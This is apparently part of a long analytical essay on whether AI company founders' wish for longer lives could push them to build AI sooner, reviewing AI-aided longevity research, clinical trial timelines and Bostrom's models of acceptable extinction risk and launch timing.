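| Bezos | None about lifespan | No |

### Can we trust what they say?

People who want to live indefinitely may be embarrassed to admit it, so we should look at what they do. The forum poster who blamed the AI race on the fear of death thought they were embarrassed, and used Altman as an example. According to the poster, Altman tells the media that he has no interest in living forever and only wants to add ten years of healthspan, because that sounds moderate, and then signs up with Nectome. The poster added that most people who work on longevity will also insist that they only want everyone to be healthier.

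Diamandis has no professional reason to be shy about longevity. He sells trips, at $70,000 a person, on which customers meet scientists and secure experimental therapies for themselves, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). He told Musk that he would like to double his lifespan and reach at least 120 or 150, but even he said he was not sure he wanted to talk about immortality. The head of an AI company, who has regulators to reassure, might well avoid the subject.

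The example of Altman doesn't work because the poster has the order backwards. Altman paid his deposit by 2018, three years before he funded Retro and five years before the public learned of that funding. He also told a journalist on the record that he expected to have his brain uploaded, so embarrassment did not lead him to give a moderate answer in public and then quietly do something stranger.

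The poster's reading is also weak because no statement could count against it. The poster could take even Musk's remark that death has benefits as a sign that he was hiding the wish.

Embarrassment can make a founder's moderate statement weaker evidence against a strong wish to live much longer, but it cannot by itself make the statement evidence for that wish. Suppose 60 percent of founders who secretly want another fifty years would speak moderately about it, as would 90 percent of founders who don't. If we first thought a founder was equally likely to be either kind, hearing him speak moderately should lower our estimate that he has the wish from 50 percent to 40 percent. Moderate talk would raise the estimate only if it were more common among founders who have the wish than among those who don't, and nobody has given a reason to think it is.

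Actions are a better test than words, provided we decide in advance what to look for. Someone who badly wanted decades more of life would probably fund research, try treatments and monitor his health closely. Altman does at least some of this, having funded Retro and taking metformin. Musk does much less. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts him with billionaires who have put millions into longevity start-ups. Diamandis has repeatedly invited him to a clinic that sequences patients' genomes and scans their whole bodies. In January 2026 Musk answered that he had recently had an MRI scan and that neither his doctors nor Grok, his company's AI model, had found anything. In March he asked what anyone was supposed to do with such scans. Both men's actions are consistent with what they have said, which is some reason to believe them.

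Actions can mislead too. Without Thiel's explanation, his cryonics contract would look like proof that he expects to come back from the dead.

AI leaders also have a reason to exaggerate their interest in medicine. Promising to cure cancer is a good answer to politicians who want to restrict AI, and it sounds better than promising to automate office work. Amodei admits in his essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI. Founders may therefore overstate their wish to cure other people, even if embarrassment leads them to understate their own wish to live forever.

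Statements that are awkward for the speaker therefore deserve more weight. Brin gained nothing obvious by disclosing his genetic risk publicly, and Altman's remark about the cloud invited ridicule. By contrast, Hassabis and Ellison risk nothing by saying that AI will cure diseases, though they may sincerely believe it.

Outsiders who distrust an AI leader's stated motives do not necessarily suspect a fear of death. The mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled by Amodei's willingness to press ahead despite the danger that AI will kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that "glory and ambition" probably drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do, basing this largely on the heroic ending of Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Ambition would explain why a man wants to lead an AI company even if he never thought about his own death.

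### Who meets the first condition?

Of the people who run frontier AI developers, Altman is the most likely to meet the first condition. He has said he expects a kind of survival after his body dies, and he put a large part of his liquid wealth into ageing research. But he has not said how many more years he wants or what he would risk to get them. Thiel probably meets the condition too, though he does not run a frontier AI developer.

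Amodei wants longer lives for everyone, and Hassabis wants to cure disease. Both would probably accept another fifty healthy years, but a wish that nearly everyone shares does not explain why one person would go to unusual lengths to satisfy it. Nothing that Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg or Page has said suggests that his own wish is unusually strong.

Musk controls a frontier AI developer, but he has said for years that he does not want to live very long. His case does not fit easily with the view that founders want to control AI because they want to live longer.

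## How soon could AI lengthen human lives?

Altman and Thiel may badly want to live much longer, but AI matters to that wish only if it can help produce a treatment before they die, which is the second condition. With today's medicine, Altman, who is 41, might live about forty more years, and Thiel, who is 59, about twenty-five.

### From idea to patient

Researchers who want a drug against ageing first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they want to change. Next they design a molecule or a gene therapy that acts on the target, and test it in cells and animals. If it seems to work and does no obvious harm, they test it in people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, and Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then decides whether doctors may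 prescribe it.

According to figures published by OpenAI, developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years, and the median drug spends 8.3 of them in clinical development. The average trial length rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review from about 27 months to 10, or about 6 percent of the total development time. So if AI found a perfect drug tomorrow and nothing else changed, patients would still wait more than eight years for it.

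AI can help most with the early steps. It can search genetic data for targets, propose molecules that fit them, and narrow down combinations of genes. Humans have roughly 1,600 transcription factors, so there are about 680 million ways to choose three of them for a reprogramming treatment. No laboratory could try them all, but researchers can use a model trained on a few thousand results to help choose which to try next.

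A good enough model of a whole cell would let researchers skip many experiments, but it would need data to learn from. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, says AI will run into a bottleneck on questions where nobody can scale up the data. Human ageing looks like one of those questions, because it may take ten years to get an answer from a person, whereas a dish of skin cells can give one in ten days.

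The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) suggests that AI may help pick doses in trials and find measurable signs that a drug is working. The article adds that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients.

The results so far fit this pattern. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. Their Phase 1 pass rate was 80 to 90 percent, compared with about 50 percent for ordinary drugs, but their Phase 2 pass rate was around 40 percent, which is typical. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but no better than other methods at picking ones that work. According to OpenAI, 7.9 percent of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 50 to 85 percent and changed nothing later, about 13 percent would win approval.

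### Redesigning the reprogramming proteins

OpenAI's work with Retro Biosciences, the ageing company that Altman funded, is an example of what AI can do at the design stage. The four proteins that Yamanaka identified usually convert fewer than 0.1 percent of cells, can take three weeks or more, and work even less well in cells from old donors. Improving them by trial and error is hard because researchers usually change only a few amino acids at a time. Two of the proteins, SOX2 and KLF4, are chains of 317 and 513 amino acids, so the number of possible variants is around 1 followed by a thousand zeros.

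OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company built GPT-4b micro for the job by taking a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. Many of these came with written descriptions, related sequences from other species and lists of proteins that interact with each other, so a scientist could ask the model for a protein with particular properties. This approach suited the Yamanaka proteins, large parts of which have no single shape for a designer to work from.

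Retro's scientists tested the model's suggestions in human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30 percent of its SOX2 variants outperformed the natural protein, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. The success rate in ordinary screens is below 10 percent. Nearly half of its KLF4 variants were also improvements, compared with one in 19 in an earlier effort where experts chose single changes by hand. When the team combined the best variants of both proteins, the cells produced more than fifty times as much of certain stem-cell markers as with the natural proteins.

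The fiftyfold figure measures how readily skin cells turn into stem cells, not how much younger they become. Partial reprogramming is meant to stop well before cells become stem cells, partly because stem cells can form tumours. More powerful proteins might make it harder to stop in time.

A second experiment was more relevant to ageing. The team broke the cells' DNA with doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, and found fewer breaks afterwards in cells that had received the new proteins. The difference between one of the new combinations and the natural proteins had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in 25 if the two were equally good. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, and a dose of chemotherapy is a poor model of seventy years of ageing.

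Boris Power, who leads OpenAI's research partnerships, says researchers can now make progress in days on problems that once took years. That is believable for designing a protein, but Retro's cells still needed about ten days to form colonies, however good the model was, and the team then had to repeat the work with other cell types and donors. A mouse study takes months or years, and a human trial takes even longer.

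### Rentosertib and the ageing clocks

Rentosertib has got much further, and patients have already taken it. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target, the protein TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, but the company also had ageing in mind. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that Insilico's software linked TNIK to fibrosis and to six of the recognised hallmarks of ageing.

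Insilico went from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* compares this with an industry standard of three to five years, so AI may have saved 1.5 to 3.5 years. Researchers then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers in Phase 1 and 71 patients in Phase 2a. The patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

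Patients taking 60 milligrams of rentosertib once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, four of them while also taking an older lung drug, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. Rentosertib entered Phase 3 in July 2026.

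In September 2026 Insilico published a second analysis to test whether the drug had also slowed ageing. It used six ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age or risk of death, in this case from blood proteins. Of the 71 patients, 42 had provided the necessary samples. All six clocks gave younger readings for treated patients. The biggest change came in week four among people taking 30 milligrams twice a day. Their readings were 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks trained on calendar age.

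The chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt was impressed that the clocks agreed, since they use different proteins and training data. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk in one model produced the result. But all six clocks were applied to blood from the same patients. Lung fibrosis changes blood proteins, so a drug that healed the lungs could change every clock's result without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body.

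The peer-review file for Zhavoronkov's *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (2026) shows that referees pressed this point before publication. Insilico replied that improvement in a patient's lungs was only weakly correlated with the change in that patient's clock readings, so it could not fully explain that change. The reply is reasonable, but with about ten people in each group and noisy measurements, the correlation could look weak even if lung improvement fully explained the change in clock readings.

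The referees raised two other problems. Readings on several clocks moved back towards their starting values between weeks four and twelve. The analysis also included only patients who finished the trial without a serious side effect that made them stop, so it may overstate the drug's benefits. Insilico's researchers now call rentosertib a candidate that needs more validation. A trial in older people with healthy lungs would be a much better test of whether it slows ageing.

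### Partial reprogramming in the eye

ER-100 is the treatment in Life Biosciences' trial of partial reprogramming. Doctors inject one eye with harmless viruses that carry the genes for three of Yamanaka's four proteins, leaving out MYC, which can promote cancer. The patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks, and the genes are active only while they take it. In 2020 researchers at Harvard used the same three genes to restore lost vision in mice. Life Biosciences announced its first patient in June 2026, more than five years after the mouse result.

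The trial will treat up to 18 people, twelve with glaucoma and six with a condition in which the optic nerve suddenly loses its blood supply, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*. At each new dose, doctors will treat one person and watch for 28 days before treating two more. They will follow everyone for up to five years. There is no control group, and both doctors and patients know who has received the treatment.

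Researchers presented the first results on 8 October 2026, as Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*. Three people with glaucoma had received the lowest dose, and none had a serious side effect in 56 days. Two of them did better on a test of the dimmest light a person can see at many points across the field of vision. In each, at least 28 percent of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, according to Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration*. The safety board recommended tripling the dose.

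Scores on this test vary from day to day, especially in damaged parts of the eye, and patients often improve with practice. The untreated eye could serve as a rough comparison, but Life Biosciences gives no figures for it. Day 56 was also when the course of antibiotics ended, so these results do not show whether the improvement lasts once the genes switch off.

Even a lasting improvement would not prove that the treatment had made cells younger. Pete Williams, who studies the optic nerve at the Centre for Eye Research Australia, says in the Scientific American article *World-first* that whether it does so is a bigger question than whether it helps patients. Treating one eye is also far from rejuvenating a whole body. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine company, thinks the eye is a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson,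 chief scientific officer of the company developing the treatment, says it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet.

ER-100 also bears on the second condition because its three proteins are natural ones that biologists identified twenty years ago without modern AI. If partial reprogramming turns out to lengthen lives, AI may have improved the treatment or brought it sooner, but the idea did not come from AI.

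### How long does proof take?

Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* argues that even if we already had a treatment that lengthened life by 50 percent, we would need at least fifty years to prove that it works. This is right if proof means watching people reach 120, but a powerful treatment would show clear effects much sooner.

Mortality hazard, the probability that a person dies within a given year, roughly doubles with every eight years of adult age, so halving it is about as good as becoming eight years younger. Suppose a treatment halves the hazard for people of about seventy, from 2 percent to 1 percent. By the standard formula for survival trials, researchers would need about 65 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. That many people would probably die during a five-year trial of 900. If the treatment cut the hazard by only a fifth, researchers would need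 about 630 deaths, and so more than 7,000 people over the same five years.

Better drugs could therefore shorten trials, since a strong effect improves both a trial's chance of success and its speed. This partly answers Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, which objects that Amodei confuses these two different things. Researchers must still recruit patients and follow them for years, as Asimov Press rightly says. A five-year trial also could not show that a benefit lasts for thirty years.

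Researchers could save more time if they could measure ageing directly instead of waiting for deaths. Ageing clocks might eventually allow that, but no regulator will yet license a drug because it changes a clock's reading. A clock can predict death well and still be a bad guide to treatment. Grey hair, for example, is a sign of age, but dyeing it does not make anyone live longer. To test a clock as a guide to treatment, researchers have to lower its reading in a large group of people and wait to see whether fewer of them die. A few slow trials of this kind might be enough to make many later ones quick.

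Safety also takes time to establish, because trials have to include many people and follow them for years. If three people take a treatment and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 63 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 18 people and no harm, it could be 15 percent. Ruling out a risk of more than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 people. Someone going blind may accept a fairly large risk, but a healthy founder of fifty has much more to lose. Cancer is the main fear with reprogramming, and a tumour can take years to appear. More intelligence might make it possible to predict which cells are likely to become cancerous, but people would still have to live with the treatment for years before anyone could be sure it was safe.

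### The forecasts

Amodei's forecast of a lifespan of 150 rests on the claim that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. According to *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* in Tom's Guide, he thinks this much progress would double lifespan because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, which makes another doubling "on trend".

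This is the weakest part of his argument, because much of the twentieth century's gain in life expectancy came from saving children. Imagine a country where a third of children die in infancy and everyone else dies at 60. Life expectancy there is 40. If doctors save all the children, it rises to 60, though nobody lives longer than the oldest people did before. Older people gained too in the twentieth century, but the longest verified life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. To raise the average to 150, medicine would have to keep people alive well past that age, which it has never done, so the old trend is little evidence of whether it can.

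The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues make the best-known sceptical case in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest, and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. Curing a single disease adds little to average life expectancy, as Page pointed out about cancer.

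*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* offers several replies. The slowdown is uneven, and parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland are still making progress. In the 1960s, many people thought the big gains were over, just before better treatment of heart disease produced more. Human lifespans have also repeatedly passed limits researchers had proposed. These are good reasons to expect people to gain a few more years, but they give little support to a figure of 150.

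Olshansky's case and Amodei's conflict less than they appear to, because Olshansky's conclusion depends on medicine failing to slow ageing, and Amodei expects AI to help it succeed. Who is right depends mostly on whether human ageing can be slowed substantially, and the evidence that it can comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* points out that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and that reprogramming has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. But worms live for a few weeks, and what works on them may do little for a species that already lives for eighty years. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that anyone can hold back ageing throughout the body without serious side effects.

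The most optimistic dates leave little time for clinical trials. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s, and Hassabis has said that the end of disease may be a decade or so away. A drug that enters Phase 1 in January 2027 and takes the median time will finish clinical development in 2035. The treatments Kurzweil's forecast depends on should therefore be in trials already, but those now in trials, like ER-100, target single diseases. His date could still be right if trials become much faster or if people take treatments before trials have shown that they work.

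An earlier forecast, *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), argued that even a modest success against ageing could soon lead to far more. More than twenty years later, researchers still haven't achieved that modest success. This is a reason to be cautious about the dates in current forecasts, but it doesn't refute them, because de Grey was writing long before today's AI.

Amodei himself accepts that biology limits how fast progress can be made. Lockwood, in *From Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes him as very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. In June 2026 Amodei warned that the institutions that evaluate new medicines may struggle to keep up with the number of drug candidates AI produces, according to The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients*.

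### Would the founders need AI?

How much AI matters to a founder depends on his age and on which steps of developing treatments it speeds up. Suppose adding thirty healthy years takes three rounds of treatments, and each round must build on the results of the last one in people. Suppose each round takes fourteen years, five for discovery and nine for trials and approval. The number of rounds is invented, but the times are close to the usual ones.

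| What AI speeds up | Years for three rounds | Altman's age (now 41) | Bezos's age (now 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 83 | 104 |
| Discovery, from five years to one | 30 | 71 | 92 |
| Discovery, and trials from nine years to five | 18 | 59 | 80 |

On these assumptions, Altman might live to see the third round without help from AI, though he would be old and have less healthy life left to extend. Bezos would almost certainly miss it. Faster discovery alone would probably not be enough for him to reach it; he would also need faster trials. AI could help more than the table suggests if it got treatments right sooner, so that only two rounds were needed. It would help less if the biology is harder than expected, in which case perhaps no founder alive today would benefit.

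The second condition is therefore plausible for founders in their fifties and sixties, and less clearly true for Altman. More intelligence would speed up choosing targets, designing drugs and analysing results, and it would probably prevent some failures. It could also make trials easier to organise and help find better measures of ageing. But it would do much less to shorten the wait to see whether a treated person gets cancer or dies, and the length of that wait may determine whether a founder of sixty gets the treatment in time. Ellison is 82, and even on the fastest schedule in the table he would be 100 when the third round arrived.

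## Does wanting a longer life favour building AI sooner?

If a founder of sixty needs AI to get a treatment for ageing in time, he has a reason to want AI soon, but also a reason for caution, because AI might kill him. Which reason is stronger depends on how many years he could gain or lose and how quickly researchers are making AI safer, while his wealth matters less than one might expect.

### Years and money

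The economists Hall and Jones (2007) argue that health takes a growing share of spending as countries get richer because the marginal utility of money diminishes, while the value of extra years of life stays steadier. Someone with two cars gains little from a third, but another year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they already have.

Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from a year in which he spends c dollars, and u′(c) the welfare he gets from one more dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives the dollar value to him of an extra year, u(c)/u′(c). One simple welfare function is u(c) = b − 1/c, where the constant b sets how good it is to be alive at all. Then u′(c) = 1/c², and a year is worth bc² − c. Because of the squared term, the value of a year rises faster than spending.

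Suppose we measure c in hundreds of thousands of dollars and set b at 5. Someone who spends $100,000 a year then values an extra year at 5 − 1 = 4 units, or $400,000. Someone who spends $1 million a year values it at 500 − 10 = 490 units, or $49 million. The second person spends ten times as much as the first and would pay more than 120 times as much for the extra year.

The exact sums are unreliable. Setting b to 5 implies that life on less than $20,000 a year is worse than no life, which is plainly false for billions of people. It also implies that someone who spends $100 million a year would value an extra year at about $500 billion, more than nearly anyone owns. The logarithm in the earlier toy calculation gives a more believable $1.15 billion. With the logarithm, the value of a year still rises faster than spending, but only modestly, from 4.6 times yearly spending at $100,000 to 11.5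 times at $100 million.

A billionaire would pay far more for an extra year of life than other people would, mainly because each dollar matters so little to him. In welfare terms, his year is only slightly better than theirs. The utility of a year, u(c), is 4 for someone spending $100,000, 4.9 at $1 million and 4.999 at $100 million. He therefore has no reason to accept a greater risk of death than they would to gain an extra year.

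A person's wealth affects which rewards could justify a risk of death. Suppose AI will either kill a person or make him infinitely rich for the rest of a normal lifespan. With this welfare function, the person who spends $100,000 should accept up to a 20 percent risk of death, the one who spends $1 million up to 2 percent, and the one who spends $100 million only 0.02 percent. If the reward instead doubled their remaining years at their present spending, all three should accept up to 50 percent. So if a billionaire takes a serious risk with AI for his own sake, extra years explain it much better than extra money. The calculation leaves out power and fame, which might also explain it.

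### Surgery or Russian roulette?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk people alive today should accept for the sake of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to find cures for disease and ageing. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will otherwise die of the disease, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

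His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If it is never launched, the average person has about forty years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over thirty. He assumes that if people survive the launch, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 percent a year. People would still die in accidents, but on average only after about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 percent.

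If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy only from forty years to sixty, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. A founder hoping for thirty more years is much closer to this case than to the one behind the 97 percent figure, which assumes a far larger gain.

The case for building AI sooner also depends on valuing a year of life in 3400 as much as next year. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year, for people who care less about the further future. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years in present terms and forty are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the one people already expect.

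The later models also include risk aversion. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He represents this reluctance by valuing *x* years of life at *x* to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with those preferences would refuse that bet but accept one that multiplied his remaining years by 2.6 if he won. I suspect many people would refuse that too, in which case 0.74 understates their caution.

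The first row of the table gives Bostrom's own results. The other rows apply his discount rate and his measure of risk aversion to the same choice between now and never.

| How a person values years | Break-even risk if AI gives 1,400 years instead of 40 | Break-even risk if AI gives 60 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| With risk aversion | 93% | 26% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 15% |
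| With both | 35% | 11% |

Even 11 percent is a very high risk of killing everyone, so the argument still holds under cautious assumptions. The table leaves out any possible improvement in the quality of life. Bostrom usually assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which raises all these figures. That assumption is plausible for someone poor or ill, but less so for a healthy billionaire. He accepts that people who are comfortable and secure should generally prefer a later launch than people who are old, sick or poor.

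Charles Jones, who wrote the 2007 paper with Hall, studies the same trade-off for society as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. The best duration depends heavily on how fast the marginal utility of money diminishes. If the AI also lowers mortality, the planner should tolerate a much greater total risk. As in the calculation about the three spenders, people who already have plenty should risk little for more wealth but might risk a good deal for more life.

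### How long to wait

People could delay building AI, much as a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it, though he may die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives them an average of forty more years to live.

The best moment to launch is when another year of safety work would save no more expected life than another year of waiting would lose. If *h* is the yearly hazard of death before launch, *m* the hazard after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the launch risk falls, the risk at that moment is (*h* − *m*)/(*h* + *r*). Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The formula gives 18.6 percent, which the risk reaches after about eight months. Another year of work would then lower the risk by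 a little under two percentage points, saving about as much expected life as another year of ordinary deaths would take.

Waiting longest makes sense when the danger is great and progress is steady but slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If the risk halves every year, it is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. Discounting changes that last answer completely: at 3 percent, the best wait becomes 29 years. (One of the published figures is wrong. A reader who rebuilt the model for the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year calls for a wait of about 31 years, not 14.)

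Bostrom thinks safety work would go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers could study the finished system and use it to help them. In one scenario where AGI is already available, the risk from deploying it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for three and a half months, by 25 percent over the following year, and then by only 5 percent a year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, just long enough to finish the two fast stages. By then the risk would be about 10 percent.

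If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they should often bring it forward to reach this productive period for safety research sooner. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. His advice depends on a guess about how safety research will go. It also requires a developer to be able to pause for a year after finishing the system, which a company may not be able to do if its rivals are three months behind.

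### A founder of 41 and a founder of 82

A constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year is a reasonable approximation for the world's population, but it is wrong for almost any individual. A man of 41 may well have forty years left, yet he is very unlikely to die this year or next. Most of his risk comes after seventy, so a year spent waiting for AI is much less dangerous for him now than it will be when he is old.

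The table shows how much this matters, using the same round figures for the mortality hazard as before, 2 percent at seventy and doubling every eight years. These figures do not come from an official life table, and rich men probably have somewhat lower mortality. The ages are those of Altman, Bezos and Ellison. The last row applies Bostrom's rule with each man's own rising hazard, and assumes that the risk of AI killing everyone starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

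| | Age 41 | Age 62 | Age 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years left without AI | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Chance of dying this year | 0.16% | 1% | 5.7% |
| Break-even risk, now or never, for 1,400 years | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Best time to wait before launch | 14 years | 5 years | None |

The break-even risk barely changes with age because 1,400 years is so much longer than either the forty years a man would otherwise have left at 41 or the nine he would have left at 82. Age matters more when the gain is smaller. If AI added only twenty years to each man's life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent at 41 and 69 percent at 82.

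A year's delay is about 35 times as dangerous for the man of 82 as for the man of 41. The older man should launch at once and accept the full 20 percent risk, while the younger man should wait until the risk falls to about 4 percent. He has a better than 95 percent chance of living that long.

A wish to live longer doesn't easily explain why the heads of AI companies would hurry. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg are all in their early forties. Launching AI six months earlier would raise a 41-year-old's chance of living to see it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If hurrying made AI even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to kill him, he would be worse off. Someone who wants a very long life should be more patient, because he has so much to lose if the launch goes wrong.

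A founder who wants to live much longer would have a selfish reason to hurry if he thought AI was already fairly safe. With a starting risk of 1 percent, he should wait only about eight months. He would also have a reason to hurry if he thought delay would not make AI safer, perhaps because less careful rivals would launch first. Someone with no interest in reaching 150 could hold either of these beliefs about AI. Bostrom also mentions that some people may want to accelerate AGI for glory, profit or influence.

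Ellison, at 82, does fit the argument for building AI sooner, but he does not run a frontier AI developer, and the hope he has voiced is for a cancer cure.

### Objections

Many readers took the 97 percent figure as a recommendation. One said in the forum discussion that the model made such a risk "acceptable". Bostrom replied that the model showed only that life expectancy would rise, and that it ignored much that matters. Others called the 1,400 years arbitrary. He agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to rebut people who claim that even a modest risk from AI must shorten our lives. The choice matters little once we discount the future. At 3 percent a year, an endless life is worth about 33 years in present terms, almost the same as a life of 1,400 years.

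One critic argued that the simple model has monstrous implications. Bostrom defines the risk of doom as the chance that everyone dies, but adds in a footnote that it could also be the expected fraction of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a certainty of killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option horrifying, and the critic argued that the first is even worse because humanity would probably end.

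Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The distinction between killing and allowing may help defend a voter who declines to ban AI, but it is a much weaker defence for a founder who launches the system himself.

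Häggström objects most strongly to leaving out future generations. He was shocked to see this from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom told his forum critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that its implications are worth finding out.

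Even a little concern for future people changes the result. A forum commenter reran the case in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this time assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for later generations. The best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, so a founder would not have to be exceptionally selfless to choose the longer wait.

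It is less clear whether concern for one's family favours building AI sooner. An old man may want to delay AI for the sake of his grandchildren, who have plenty of time. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who don't have much time left, and he thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for people already alive, but it leaves out a founder's future grandchildren, who would never exist if AI killed everyone.

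Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He expects that the average person, if asked how great a risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would question your sanity rather than name a percentage. Answers to such a strange question may not be worth much, but he sensibly concludes from them that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that we can study which timing would be best for people without settling who ought to decide. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

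That answer is a fair defence of the research, but it does not justify a founder in deciding for everyone else. Häggström fears that the paper will encourage Amodei to press ahead. Amodei can use a selfish calculation to work out what risk he should accept for himself, but that does not entitle him to impose the risk on eight billion people, some of whom do not want to live for centuries.

### If medicine gets there first

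Bostrom acknowledges that good treatments for ageing that don't depend on superintelligence could justify launching it much later, even if those treatments did not exist yet. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could spend fifty years making AI safer and face a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting would carry today.

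In Bostrom's scenario with AGI already available, the effect of a lower death rate on the best length of pause before launch depends on how dangerous AI is. If the annual risk of death dropped to 1 in 1,400 before launch, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years for a starting AI risk of 20 percent, but would rise from 6.3 to 18 years for a starting risk of 80 percent. Discounting limits the change because people who discount future benefits at 3 percent a year dislike waiting for a better life even when they are unlikely to die soon. If they discounted at half that rate, the best pauses would be 5.1 and 33.8 years.

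Even a much more modest treatment would matter to a particular founder. If a drug stopped a 62-year-old's yearly risk of dying from rising above 1 percent, his best wait in the earlier table would increase from about five years to nearly nine. Founders can therefore make themselves less dependent on AI by paying for research on ageing.

A commenter complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but doesn't estimate how likely longevity treatments are in the next few decades. This is a gap, because he assumes in his main tables that only superintelligence will lower mortality. Bostrom told another commenter that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to slow AI development, but that medical progress so far has been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Since trials take years, a founder of 41 might be able to count on these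 treatments, though one of 82 could not.

Freezing or otherwise preserving the brain has a similar effect. Another commenter observed that launching superintelligence at once makes little sense for someone who thinks a later one could revive preserved minds, because dying before the launch would not be final. Bostrom thinks present methods have at least a fair chance of preserving what matters, though very few people use them. Altman once expected a computer to run his mind after his death. If he still does, he has even less reason to hurry than his age suggests.

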